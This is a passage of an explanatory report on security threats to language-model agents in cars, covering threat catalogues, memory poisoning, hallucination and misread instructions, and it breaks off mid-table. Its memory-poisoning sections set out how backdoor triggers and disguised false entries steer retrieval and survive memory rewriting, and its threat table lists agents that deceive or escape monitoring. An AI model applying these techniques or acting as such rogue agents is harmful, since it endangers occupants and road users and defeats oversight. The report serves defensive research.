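# Security threats to language-model agents in cars, from supervised to driverless driving

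## Where language-model agents sit in a car, and who is responsible for driving

A large language model is a program that has learned to produce text by training on a great deal of it. When used as a plain chatbot, it only answers the user. A language-model agent is a system that uses such a model to plan steps, keep memory and call tools to reach a goal. Carmakers now sell cars with these agents. *Agentic Vehicles for Human-Centered Mobility* (Yu, Frank and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "agentic vehicle" for a vehicle, driven by a human or by software, in which agents influence goals, advice or driving.

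Automotive security developed around sensors, wireless links and the networks inside the car, and its standards assume that components behave in fixed, predictable ways. Security research on language models began with chatbots and office software, where a bad output might leak a document or lose some money. Eslami and Yu (2025), in *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, argue that neither field covers the case where a false sentence in an agent's memory determines the car's speed or route.

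*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as working in a loop. The model turns input from a user or the surroundings into an action, often a call to a tool such as a database or a piece of code. The tool's output then goes back to the model as new input. The agent may also write to its memory, which lasts for one session or across many. If an agent gets a fact wrong, it may act on the error, store it, and retrieve it in a later session, whereas a chatbot would only produce a wrong sentence.

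### The cabin assistant and the driving software

Language-model agents are used in two places in a car. One is the cabin assistant, which talks to the occupants and controls functions such as the phone, music and heating. The other is the software that chooses the speed, lane and route and drives the car.

Google's Gemini is a widely available cabin assistant that runs on "cars with Google built-in", which have Google's apps in the dashboard itself. Google's *Do more and have more fun with the next generation of Android* reports more than 100 such models from 16 brands. Google began sending Gemini to existing cars with Google built-in in April 2026, starting with English-speaking users in the United States, according to Android Authority's *Google expands Gemini AI rollout to cars with Google built-in* (2026). The assistant can use the manufacturer's manual to answer questions about the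 car, and it accepts loosely worded requests to change settings. In an example on Google's product page, a user complains that the cabin is foggy and freezing, and Gemini turns up the heat and switches on the window defroster. This is mostly a comfort function, but it also affects what the driver can see.

Google lists calls, messages, directions, music and car controls among the assistant's uses, and warns drivers not to rely on it for critical information or safety-related matters on the road. The assistant is also gaining access to more personal data. Leong (2026), in *Google Puts Gemini AI In The Passenger Seat To Co-Pilot Android Auto*, reported in October that Google was bringing Personal Intelligence, its personalisation feature for Gemini, to these cars and to Android Auto, the version that runs from a phone. Walford (2026), in *GM to Build It's Own AI in-Dash Assistant*, reported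 in August that General Motors, which began rolling out Gemini earlier in 2026, plans to add its own assistant alongside it.

Tesla has widened the permissions of its assistant, Grok, since launch. Tesla's *Grok* help page describes a beta version that "does not issue commands to your vehicle". In July 2026, Tesla announced a summer update that lets Grok make calls, play music, set the climate control and open the glovebox, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*特斯拉公布2026年夏季软件更新，Grok拓展车控能力、导航记忆偏好路线等*, 2026). The update also extends automatic navigation to places the driver visits often. The system plans a route there without being asked if it rates the trip as likely enough.

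Neither Google nor Tesla lists steering, braking or speed among the things its assistant may control. But Tesla's assistant, Grok, can add stops and change the navigation route during a drive. When Tesla's Full Self-Driving software is following that route, an occupant's request to Grok can change where the software drives the car.

Tesla intends to let owners direct Full Self-Driving by speaking to Grok. IT之家's *特斯拉正开发Grok语音控制FSD功能，未来可像与司机对话般指挥自动驾驶* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, replied "Working on it" to an owner who wanted to tell the system which driveway to pull into. Elon Musk had said in June that voice control through Grok would arrive in about three months. Owners could, for example, ask the car to turn left at the next stop sign or park away from other cars. Musk has also said that the driving software will remember how an owner likes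 to park at home or at work, so stored personal preferences would affect how the car moves.

Language models can also be part of the driving software itself. Researchers are developing vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and words and produce driving actions. Yu and colleagues expect these models to supplement conventional driving software for now, and list verification and accountability among the unsolved problems.

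### Who must notice and correct an error

The usual scale for how far a car drives itself runs from 0 to 5 and is published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. It sets out how driving duties are divided between the human and the car, though people often read it as a ranking of how clever the car is. For security, the scale matters mainly because it shows who must notice and correct a problem when something goes wrong.

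At Levels 0 to 2, the driver must watch the road. Level 0 has no sustained automation, Level 1 software handles either steering or speed, and Level 2 software handles both. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, despite its name, is a Level 2 system. At Level 3, the software watches the road, and the human must take over when prompted. At Level 4, the software must also handle problems without human help, for instance by coming to a safe stop, but it drives only within set conditions, such as a particular part of a city. Waymo's robotaxis work this way. Level 5 would work without those limits, and no system has reached it.

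Level 3 is rare on the road. Mercedes-Benz offered it for motorway traffic jams at up to 40 miles per hour and withdrew it in January 2026 in favour of an upcoming Level 2 feature. The practical contrast is therefore between supervised driving at Level 2, where a human in the car must watch and intervene, and driverless driving at Level 4 and above, where nobody in the car has to do either.

SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) assigns a level to whichever feature is running, so one car can move between levels in a single trip. Under the standard, a driver who stops watching the road is neglecting the role but still holds it. The level therefore determines who is supposed to catch an error, but it is a poor guide to whether that person will.

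Third, the SAE scale excludes systems that only inform, alert or warn a driver, because they neither perform the driving task nor change the driver's role in it. A cabin agent that reads a driver's calendar, checks the traffic and recommends leaving the motorway may have a large effect on where the car goes. The car is still at Level 0 throughout, so a separate scale is needed to describe the agent.

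### The path of one request

Eslami and Yu, of McGill University, propose a design for in-car agents with three parts. A Personal Agent talks to the occupants, remembers their preferences and passes on what they want. A Driving Strategy Agent uses this information and road conditions to propose actions such as a target speed, a lane change or a route. A safety check then filters the proposals by fixed rules and does no reasoning of its own.

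Suppose someone gets in on a weekday morning and says "I'm late." (This is an illustration; Eslami and Yu's tests mix urgent and routine requests.) The Personal Agent has to work out what this means. Its long-term memory might record that this person goes to the office on weekday mornings and dislikes toll roads, and it may query an outside map or traffic service. It then writes a short description of the goal, which is to reach the office as early as possible and avoid tolls if doing so adds little time. The description doesn't specify any manoeuvre because the Personal Agent has no authority to choose one.

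The Driving Strategy Agent receives that description along with other inputs, including sensor summaries, traffic conditions, traffic rules and V2X messages, which are wireless messages between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside units or networks. It compares several ways of meeting the goal and proposes one, such as taking the ring road at 90 km/h and moving to the faster lane, but it cannot control the brakes or steering.

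The proposal goes to the safety check, which tests it against the space the car must keep clear around itself, limits on acceleration and on how abruptly acceleration may change, the shape of the road, and traffic law. The check then approves the proposal, sends it back for revision, or substitutes something more cautious. If the Driving Strategy Agent had proposed 110 km/h where the limit is 90, the proposal would have failed this check. But the check cannot verify whether anyone was really late, so a lawful and physically safe proposal passes even when the reason for it is false.

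The agents' role depends on who is driving. When a human drives, they mostly supply help and summaries. For example, a voice suggests the ring road, and the driver decides whether to take it. When software drives, the approved proposal goes to the conventional control software, which steers and brakes accordingly. Eslami and Yu analyse only these two modes, manual and autonomous. Supervised driving falls between them, because the car acts on the proposal immediately, as a driverless car does, but a human still has the duty to object.

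The work is split so that no single part can interpret the occupant, devise a manoeuvre and authorise it. Eslami and Yu leave out an orchestrator, an agent that would assign tasks to the others, because they think it would give attackers more to target without making the car safer. They also leave for later work a safety monitor that can reason, and recommend that any such monitor never be able to overrule the fixed rules.

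This design is conceptual, and the paper acknowledges that the parts may be less separate in a real car, where the two agents could share memory and computing hardware. The design is still useful because it shows where each kind of error could start and where something might stop it.

### How much an agent may remember, plan and do

Eslami and Yu describe the agent itself with six agency levels:

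- Level 0, reactive tools: fixed rules with no memory or planning, such as a standard driver-assistance alert.
- Level 1, assisted agents: they interpret the situation and make recommendations, but hold information only briefly and cannot plan or use tools on their own.
- Level 2, task agents: they carry out a bounded task in several steps towards a goal the user has set, with memory for that task and access to a few tools.
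- Level 3, contextual agents: they draw on long-term context, adapt their objectives to conditions and weigh goals against each other.
- Level 4, collaborative agents: they negotiate and share information with other agents, and keep a lasting memory for their role.
- Level 5, general agents: they set goals for themselves, use tools across many domains and revise their own plans.

Judging by their makers' descriptions, the 2026 versions of Gemini and Grok look like Level 2 agents, though personalisation brings them closer to Level 3. This placement is rough because neither company uses the scale. Su and colleagues use a different scale, from 1 to 5, and put Alexa and Siri at Level 2 when those assistants run routines or manage a calendar. Yu and colleagues use another, from 0 to 4. A reference to "Level 3" therefore means very little unless the scale is named.

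A car's level on any of these scales need not match its SAE level. Yu and colleagues distinguish autonomy, which concerns what to do and how to do it, from agency, which concerns why to do it and what else could be done. A human-driven car can host a highly capable agent because remembering, planning and negotiating don't require control of the steering wheel. The agent does need some way to get its plans carried out, and a driver who follows its directions can provide one. Yu and colleagues compare this to a person with very limited movement who acts on the world through an eye-gaze interface. They call the arrangement informed or instructed driving, and they think some vehicles will develop this way first, with the agent maturing while people continue to drive.

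A car that drives itself can also have low agency. Yu and colleagues imagine a passenger who has a heart attack in a self-driving car. A car with low agency might drive flawlessly to the original destination, whereas one with high agency could detect that something is wrong, contact the emergency services and head for a hospital.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that industry accounts often treat agency as the next stage after automation and autonomy, but they argue that forming goals and dealing with people are different in kind from executing a task. One can doubt that claim and still want two scales for security work, because the agency level determines what an attacker can corrupt, while the SAE level determines who is in a position to catch the result of an attack. For example, an attacker cannot poison the memory of a system that has none. The two scales do interact, and Eslami and Yu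 rate most threats as more severe when software drives, even at the same agency level.

### What can go wrong

Threat modelling means working out in advance how a system could come to harm. A simple threat model identifies the assets worth protecting, the attacker, the entry point and the effect. For a cabin assistant, the asset might be the driver's stored preferences, the attacker a passenger with a grudge, the entry point an ordinary conversation, and the effect a car that behaves oddly for weeks. A threat can also exist without an attacker, since an agent may invent a road closure on its own.

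The best-known catalogue of such threats to agents is *Agentic AI* (2025), published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that issues guidance on software security. It covers agents in general and was not written specifically for vehicles. The December 2025 version has seventeen entries. Eslami and Yu use the first fifteen, which appear below in plain words.

| No. | Threat | What happens |
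|---|---|---|
| T1 | Memory poisoning | An attacker plants false entries in what the agent stores and later retrieves. |
| T2 | Tool misuse | Misleading input leads the agent to call the wrong tool, or the right tool with harmful inputs, within its permissions. |
| T3 | Privilege compromise | Weak permission settings let an agent or an outsider do what only a more trusted role should do. |
| T4 | Resource overload | A flood of requests slows the agent down or cuts its reasoning short. |
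| T5 | Cascading hallucination | Later reasoning steps treat an invented or mistaken detail as fact and build on it. |
| T6 | Intent breaking and goal manipulation | The agent ends up pursuing a goal its user did not set. |
| T7 | Misaligned and deceptive behaviour | The agent pursues its goal by harmful or forbidden means, or conceals what it is doing. |
| T8 | Repudiation and untraceability | Poor records leave nobody able to establish which agent did what, or why. |
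| T9 | Identity spoofing | An attacker poses as a trusted user, vehicle, roadside unit or agent. |
| T10 | Overwhelming the human in the loop | So many alerts and questions arrive that the person responds without thinking. |
| T11 | Unexpected remote code execution | An attacker gets code of their own to run through the agent's tools. |
| T12 | Agent communication poisoning | False messages enter the channel between agents. |
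| T13 | Rogue agents | A compromised agent acts outside its role and escapes monitoring. |
| T14 | Human attacks on multi-agent systems | A person exploits the way agents trust one another and hand over tasks. |
| T15 | Human manipulation | The agent misleads a user who has come to trust it. |

The two later entries are abuse of the protocols that connect agents and tools, and compromise of the supply chain, such as a tampered model or software library. The categories overlap. For example, attackers often use a forged identity (T9) to get a false message into a channel (T12), and a hallucinated detail that the agent saves to memory looks much like one that an attacker planted there.

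OWASP also released a shorter list in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, covers goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Six of the ten risks are linked to named incidents, so the list has better evidence behind it than a purely hypothetical one. All six incidents involved office, coding or general-purpose software rather than cars. One was an attack on the memory of Gemini, the model family that Google now puts in dashboards. A similar attack in a car is therefore plausible, but it might not work because the car version may store different information and have different permissions.

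Eslami and Yu divide the fifteen threats into two broader groups when they discuss how severity grows with agency. Reasoning-driven threats corrupt what the agent believes or what it thinks it is meant to do. The main ones are memory poisoning, cascading hallucination and broken intent. Delegation-driven threats, which include tool misuse, identity spoofing and communication poisoning, arise when the agent hands work to something outside itself or accepts input from it.

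The division is useful because the two groups call for different defences. OWASP recommends countering spoofed identities and poisoned channels with identity checks, minimal permissions and cryptographic authentication of messages, all of which security engineers have practised for decades. For hallucination and poisoned memory, it recommends comparing several sources, validating the content the agent stores and watching for anomalies. These measures require judgements about meaning, which are much harder to automate. For example, a valid digital signature can establish which roadside unit reported a closed road, but not whether the road is closed.

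Real attacks will not always stay on one side of the line. In one chain that Eslami and Yu trace, an attacker uses a forged identity to send the car a fake traffic update, and the Driving Strategy Agent then reasons correctly from this false information and chooses a pointless detour. Prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction, also falls on both sides. OWASP links it to both manipulated goals and misused tools, and attributes the weakness to the models' lack of a firm separation between the data they read and the instructions they follow.

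## Memory poisoning: false entries that change later driving

Memory poisoning can affect a car for much longer than a planted instruction, which usually affects an agent only while the agent is reading the text that contains it. The attacker needs access only once, and the effect may appear on a later trip. The false entry doesn't have to contain an instruction. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, found that ordinary sentences containing wrong facts were enough to ruin most of an agent's answers.

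### How a stored entry reaches a driving decision

After a conversation or a trip, the agent's software saves a record of it. The simplest systems keep the text word for word. Many newer ones have a language model pick out the facts that seem worth keeping, reword them and merge them with older entries.

When a new situation comes up, the software looks for entries that resemble it. An embedding model turns each stored entry, and the description of the new situation, into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The software compares them by cosine similarity:

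similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (‖q‖ ‖m‖)

Here q is the vector for the new situation and m is the vector for a stored entry. The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and falls as they diverge. The software takes the few entries with the highest values and pastes their text into the model's context, which is everything it reads before it answers. The model then writes its proposal from the request, the road conditions and the retrieved entries. The formula doesn't account for whether an entry is true or who supplied it, so a false entry can rank as high as a real one.

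A car could keep two kinds of memory, stored preferences and stored driving experiences. Preferences are short statements about the occupant or the car, such as a dislike of toll roads. The Personal Agent keeps them, and a false one can change the car's goals on almost every trip. Driving experiences are descriptions of past traffic situations, each paired with what the car did. Driving software retrieves them as worked examples when the road ahead looks similar, so a false one affects only how the car responds to scenes like the one it describes.

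### One false note about speed

Eslami and Yu tested a false preference in their first case study, using Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024. They added one entry to the Personal Agent's long-term memory, a preference for keeping the car below about 45 km/h because of a minor internal fault. They then ran eight driving scenarios, some urgent and some routine, with and without the entry.

Without the false memory entry, the Driving Strategy Agent proposed target speeds of 80 to 90 km/h. With it, the targets fell to between 30 and 60 km/h, even for urgent requests. In one scenario, the target fell from 80 to 40 km/h although the driver's request had not changed. Every proposal passed the safety check, since driving at 40 km/h breaks none of the physical limits it enforces.

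The model seems to have treated the note as a reason for general caution. It did not apply 45 km/h as a fixed cap, since some of the new targets were above that speed and others were well below it. The effect is therefore harder to predict from the wording of the entry. A stricter safety check would not easily solve this. For example, a rule against driving far below the speed of traffic would interfere when a car should slow down because of a real fault.

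The experiment is small, covering eight scenarios and one model that is now old, and its output is a set of proposed speeds rather than the behaviour of a moving car. Eslami and Yu also placed the note in memory themselves, so the result doesn't show how hard that would be for an outsider. It does show that one plausible sentence can pass through both agents and the safety check.

Eslami and Yu also describe a slower version, in which an attacker adds several faint cues about the occupant's preferences. Over later conversations, the Personal Agent's account of what the occupant wants becomes less accurate. The Driving Strategy Agent then plans well for the wrong goal, and nothing in the plan triggers the safety check. For example, the cues might suggest that the owner cares more and more about a smooth ride, until the car regularly takes longer routes that the owner never asked for. The cues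 can also come from outside the conversation. If the car logs a forged V2X message and uses its logs to update the preference history, the message can keep affecting trips after the transmission has stopped. Eslami and Yu derive this chain from their design and did not test the gradual version.

### Driving experiences with a hidden trigger

In the best-known experiment on false driving experiences, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tested the AgentPoison attack on three agents. One was Agent-Driver, a research system in which a language model plans a car's path from a text description of the scene. Its memory held about 23,000 driving experiences, and the researchers added 20 false ones, less than 0.1% of the total.

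AgentPoison is a backdoor attack in which the false entries have no effect until a short trigger phrase appears in the scene description. An algorithm searches for a phrase that moves any description containing it into a small, separate region of the vector space. The false entries contain the same phrase, so they are in that region too and become the nearest matches. Descriptions without the phrase fall outside that region and retrieve genuine experiences, so the agent otherwise drives normally.

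The false entries for Agent-Driver were also hard to spot by reading them. Each was a real experience in which stopping had been correct, with the phrase added. An auditor checking the recorded actions would have found them all sensible, but the model could still learn from the entries to associate the phrase with a sudden stop.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 250 driving scenes with two language models, GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 3 fine-tuned for the task. They paired each model with two retrievers, one trained by contrasting matching and non-matching texts and one trained end to end with a language model.

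| Model and retriever | All retrieved entries false | Sudden stop chosen, once that happened | Planned path strayed too far | Normal accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, contrastive | 80.0% | 68.5% | 56.8% | 91.6% → 91.1% |
| GPT-3.5, end to end | 84.4% | 64.9% | 59.6% | 92.7% → 92.0% |
| Llama 3, contrastive | 78.0% | 94.7% | 54.7% | 83.6% → 84.0% |
| Llama 3, end to end | 82.4% | 93.2% | 58.9% | 83.0% → 82.4% |

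The paper's abstract gives an average attack success rate of over 80%, which matches the 82% average for retrieval across the three agents. The average for the final effect is lower, at 63%, and for the driving agent alone it is 55 to 60%. An attack on that agent, Agent-Driver, counted as successful if the planned path over the next three seconds differed from the correct path by more than a set threshold, whether or not there was a collision.

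Going by the first two columns, the agent with Llama 3 chose a sudden stop in about three quarters of all scenes, but the path strayed too far in fewer than 60%. Some of the stops therefore made little difference to the path, perhaps because the car was already moving slowly or had reason to brake.

The attack also needs two things that are hard to get in a real car. The attacker must be able to write to the memory, which Chen and colleagues consider realistic where an outside company hosts it or where it draws on unverified sources. The trigger must then turn up in the scene description at the chosen moment. (A later attack on driving agents, *FuncPoison* (2025), goes after the library of functions they call instead of their memory, which makes it a case of tool misuse.)

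AgentPoison still works on newer models. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack in October 2026 with GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, on agents that handle health records and answer general questions. Without a defence, the attack achieved its final effect in 37.5% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the task. These agents retrieve stored examples in the same way as Agent-Driver, though they do not drive.

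### Memory systems that select and rewrite

AgentPoison assumes that an entry stays in memory exactly as the attacker wrote it. In *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) adapted the attack so that the false text arrived through conversation, and tested it against A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, three systems that extract and rewrite what they store. With plain storage, the adapted attack succeeded in 43% to 72% of cases. It succeeded in at most 2% with LangMem and Mem0, and in 6% to 31% with A-Mem.

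Rewriting defeated the attack by accident. The language model that selects facts sometimes dropped the trigger as noise and sometimes stored the trigger and the harmful content as separate entries, so a search for one no longer found the other. It also paraphrased, which changed the exact words that retrieval depended on.

Wang and colleagues then built an attack, also called MemPoison, to survive this treatment. It joins the trigger and the harmful content in one coherent statement and makes the trigger look like a proper name, because language models tend to copy names unchanged when they rewrite text. One conversational turn was enough to plant an entry. The attack succeeded in 77% to 95% of cases across the three systems, on agents for personal, medical and financial questions. After 40 further rounds of harmless dialogue, during which the systems merged, updated or discarded entries,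 it still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

These agents did not drive, but the attack route is relevant to cars. Wang and colleagues consider, among other settings, an assistant whose memory is shared by a whole team, where one member's message can affect the answers that others get. A family car whose occupants share one memory would have the same vulnerability.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracks poisoned entries for longer. In this benchmark, an agent works through a series of up to 60 separate tasks in office work, travel booking, banking and workplace chat. Poisoned text appears once, in the result of a tool call. The researchers then check whether the memory system stores the text, whether it is retrieved in later tasks, and whether the agent acts on it.

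The researchers compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent. Four stored some form of the poisoned text in about 98% or more of runs, and Mem0 stored it in 61%. The systems differed much more in how often the agent later retrieved the text and acted on it. Within a single field of work, the agent retrieved the text in 33% to 90% of later tasks and carried out the attacker's aim in 8% to 21%. When the researchers tuned the text to each memory system, the agent carried out the aim in 9% to 46% of later tasks. A false entry is therefore easy to store, but the agent may retrieve it without acting on it.

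The entries could also multiply, because an agent that acts on a false entry and then saves a record of what it did repeats the falsehood in the new record. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems, usually retrieved together with the original. They suggest that several matching entries may make a false instruction look like established practice. In a car, deleting the original note might not be enough, because records of slow trips would remain as evidence that the car drives slowly.

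Across mixed tasks, the poison's effect shrank as sessions passed in four of the five systems. In the fifth, Letta, it stayed at around 15% of tasks even more than 30 sessions later. Letta shows the agent a block of core memory on every task, so poisoned text in this block doesn't have to be retrieved by a similarity search. But when Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, the poison affected no later tasks in Letta and no more than about 5% in the other systems. In that test, it still worked at least once in 45% of the runs with a system called Memora.

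For a car, this suggests that a preference loaded at the start of every trip is a more durable target than one driving experience among thousands, and that a new car or user profile is more exposed than one with a long history. Both are inferences from office tasks, and the second depends on how the memory system works.

### Defences for agent memory

MemoryDojo compares memory designs and leaves defences to later work. Wang and colleagues tested two common defences against MemPoison. The first filters out text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. At its strictest setting, the filter cut the attack's success rate to 40%. But it also removed useful memories, and the agent's accuracy on normal questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. The second defence uses another language model to paraphrase everything before storage and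 retrieval. The attack still succeeded in 77% to 89% of cases.

Results were better for Hermes, an open-source agent in which the main language model also decides what to remember. MemPoison planted a harmful medical recommendation disguised as a user's preference. The attack succeeded in 71% of cases when Hermes ran on GPT-5.4, but in only 12% when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6. When Claude Opus 4.6 only answered questions from a memory that other software had filled, however, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. A careful model seems to help more when it controls what goes into memory than when it works from what is already there.

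That protection probably depends on the entry looking harmful. In August 2026, Karunanidhi tested harmless-looking entries, using plain false statements with no trigger or instruction, the closest match to the note about 45 km/h. He added 360 of them to the conversation histories behind 120 test questions, making up about 1.2% of the entries. The agent's accuracy fell from 85% to 30%. The memory system he tested, made by his own company, screens each entry before storing it. In a separate test, this screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections, but it blocked none of the 360 false statements. Karunanidhi argues that no text-only filter could do much better, because a false sentence can be worded exactly like a true one. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, likewise found that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning,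 and that agents which write and retrieve memories more freely are easier to exploit.

An alternative is to judge an entry by its source. Karunanidhi's system ranks entries by a weighted sum, in which the main terms are similarity and a trust score for the channel an entry came through. The trust score is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for outside material. An outside entry therefore loses to the user's own only if its advantage in similarity is smaller than

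0.7 × (weight on trust) / (weight on similarity)

With the product's default weights, 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for the other, this margin is 0.175. The false statements resembled the test questions so closely that their advantage was 0.32, so the defence made no measurable difference. Raising the trust weight to 0.35 and lowering the other to 0.45 widens the margin to 0.54, and accuracy recovered to 47.5%. But the new weights exclude almost all outside material. When Karunanidhi ran a test with no attack, in which the correct answers came from outside, accuracy dropped from 86% to 4%. A car with such weights might ignore real roadworks notices as well as forged ones. Karunanidhi proposes capping the share of retrieved entries that may come from outside, but has not built this.

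Source labels can also get lost. If an agent reads an untrusted message and then summarises the trip, the summary may be treated as the agent's own work. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) calls this laundering and reports that it defeated existing defences in up to 68% of attempts. The paper's own method sets an entry's authority by its origin when the entry is written, and raises it only if independent sources confirm the entry. No attack succeeded against this method in tests on eight leading models. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) also supports basing trust on origin, because a system that infers trust from content can give a high score to a false entry that sounds confident.

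Liu and colleagues try to repair memory that has already been poisoned. Their method, DREAM, adds a little random noise to each entry's vector, measures how stable the entry is, and gradually lowers the weight of entries that look unstable. On one set of hospital records with GPT-5.4-mini, it cut AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to about 2% and raised accuracy on normal questions from 71% to 85%. With A-MemGuard, an earlier defence that compares several lines of reasoning, the attack still succeeded 65% of the time. But a method that looks for odd vectors should work best against attacks that produce them. When the poison was misinformation planted in a team of agents, the team completed 93% of its tasks with DREAM and 90% with an ordinary language-model auditor.

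Cars have an advantage over office agents because they can check some statements against something other than text. The car's diagnostic system can confirm or rule out a mechanical fault, so a simple comparison could have caught the note in Eslami and Yu's case study before it affected speed. The car can also check a permanent speed limit against a map. Preferences are harder to check because only the occupant can say whether they are right. A car could ask before it stores a preference that affects driving, and show the owner a list of what it has stored.

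### What a driver would notice

A supervising driver would notice a sudden stop immediately, though possibly too late to prevent it. The driver can press the accelerator, but a vehicle close behind may already have had to brake.

A car doing 40 km/h on an open road where it normally does 80 is also obvious, and here the driver has time to take over. Taking over corrects the speed for that trip but leaves the false note in memory, so the problem will come back. The driver may not realise that the memory is wrong. If asked, the Personal Agent could tell the driver that the car has a minor fault, which would make the forged entry sound like a sensible precaution.

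Gradual drift is much harder to catch. If the car leaves slightly larger gaps each week, or chooses a certain road a little more often, no single trip looks wrong and the driver gets used to the change. Eslami and Yu expect such long-term drift to be difficult to trace. None of these experiments followed a real or simulated car through weeks of driving, so it is unclear how far the drift would go before someone noticed.

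In a driverless car, even the obvious effects of a false entry can persist. Passengers have no duty to watch the speed and may be unable to change it, so a car whose only fault is driving slowly could keep doing so until a passenger complains or the operator notices the pattern.

Without a driver, the memory itself may also get worse. Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which an agent takes a harmful action, nobody penalises it, and the agent stores the action as a success to repeat. A supervising driver can supply the penalty by overriding the car, if the system records the override. Without that penalty, the agent can store a needlessly slow trip that ends safely as an example of good driving.

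## Hallucination and misread intent: errors that need no attacker

An agent can also introduce a false premise without an attacker. It may misread a sign, misunderstand a request, or make up a plausible detail to fill a gap in its knowledge. Defences based on the source of information help little here, because the source is the car's own agent.

Four failures are easy to confuse. An agent may invent something that isn't in the scene, such as a road closure, or miss something that is, such as a pedestrian in fog. It may misunderstand what the occupant wants. It may also give a reason for its driving that doesn't match what the car does. These failures need different checks. Another sensor can confirm that a pedestrian is there, for example, but not which of two routes the occupant meant.

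### How a misread sign becomes a plan

Eslami and Yu give a misread speed limit as an example of how a cascading hallucination starts. The details that follow are an illustration.

A car passes a dirty 80 km/h sign, and the model that describes the scene misreads it as 30. Its description might note that the sign "appears" to show 30, but the summary for the Driving Strategy Agent gives the limit as 30, without the doubt. The agent plans for that limit. Because a limit of 30 on a wide road suggests roadworks, it also leaves larger gaps and avoids overtaking. When the occupant asks why the car is so slow, the Personal Agent gives roadworks as the reason, although no sensor detected any. If the trip record keeps that explanation, it may carry over to the next trip.

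Each step in the agent's reasoning sounds more certain than the one before, although the car has gathered no new evidence. If the first reading of a speed-limit sign had a 70% chance of being right, the chance that the plan uses the true limit is still 70%, however carefully the agent reasons afterwards. Misreading a sign is also a bad error because the car passes it only once, while the camera captures many more images of a pedestrian.

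The safety check would approve 30 km/h on this road, as it approved the low speeds in the memory experiment. Misreading a 30 sign as 80 is more dangerous, and the check can reject the proposed speed only if it gets the limit from another source, such as a map. Eslami and Yu did not test this chain, though the memory experiment makes it plausible.

### Answering without looking

An invented detail is hard to spot when a model's guesses are often right. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether 12 vision-language models, which take in images and text, answer questions about a road scene from the image or from what is generally likely. Their benchmark, DriveBench, uses clear images, images degraded in 15 ways, such as by fog or a failed camera, and completely black images.

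In a multiple-choice test on how nearby objects were moving, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 59.0% of questions correctly with clear images and 59.5% with black ones. Random guessing would give about 33%, and people scored 93.3% with clear images. The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the picture, from which a model could often guess the movement. Some models did depend on the image. The largest version of Qwen2-VL fell from 60.0% to 23.5% when the picture was black.

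People did clearly worse with damaged images, while most models' scores barely moved. This may not show robustness, because a model that isn't using the picture would score about the same when the picture gets worse. When the question mentioned the damage, GPT-4o's accuracy fell for 14 of the 15 kinds, and models more often answered that they could not tell. They could therefore recognise a bad image to some extent, but usually did not mention it unprompted, whereas a driver would want to be told about a blocked camera without having to ask.

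Newer driving models did better on a related test. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) edited camera images to erase objects that a model had named as the reason for its action, such as a stopped truck. They tested 425 cases across three models. The models' new explanations no longer treated the erased object as present, so the text followed the image in this respect. The test starts from objects a model has already noticed, so it cannot show how often a model misses one.

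In *RoboDriveVLM*, Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025) looked at planned paths instead of answers. They damaged the sensor data in six ways and the text prompt in five, using 250 driving scenes for each. Systems built on vision-language models were more robust than other driving systems to most kinds of sensor damage, but they were vulnerable to damaged prompts.

Some of that damage to the prompt could occur on an ordinary trip. In one condition, GPT-4 wrote conversations between occupants who misread a map or disagreed about whether a road was open. If the driving software receives everything people say in the cabin, it may treat a passenger's wrong guess about the road as fact.

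Liao and colleagues also changed the scoring, because language models sometimes produce no usable path at all. The usual averages leave those cases out, which flatters a model that fails often. Their collision measure adds a penalty:

score = (collision rate with damage / collision rate without) × (1 + unusable outputs / all outputs)

If damage doubles the collision rate and makes a tenth of the outputs unusable, the score is 2.2. A score of 1 means the damage made no difference.

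### Misunderstanding the occupant

Intent breaking doesn't need an attacker either. Eslami and Yu also trace it to ambiguous wording and to drift in the system's own reasoning. In *ICR-Drive*, Hamid, Cui and Liang (2026) measured how much wording alone can matter by testing two driving systems that follow written directions, LMDrive and BEVDriver, in the CARLA driving simulator. The tests were closed-loop: each action changed what the system saw next, so errors could build up.

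The researchers kept the route, weather, traffic and random seed fixed and changed only the instructions. Some versions reworded them, some removed details such as the direction of a turn, and some added typing errors. A fourth group contradicted the route, which is closer to an attack. The table gives the average percentage of the route completed.

| Instructions | LMDrive, short track | BEVDriver, short track | LMDrive, full track | BEVDriver, full track |
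|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.9 | 81.3 | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| Reworded | 59.6 | 69.4 | 47.8 | 45.2 |
| Vague | 57.7 | 62.0 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Typing errors | 62.7 | 76.2 | 59.8 | 45.7 |
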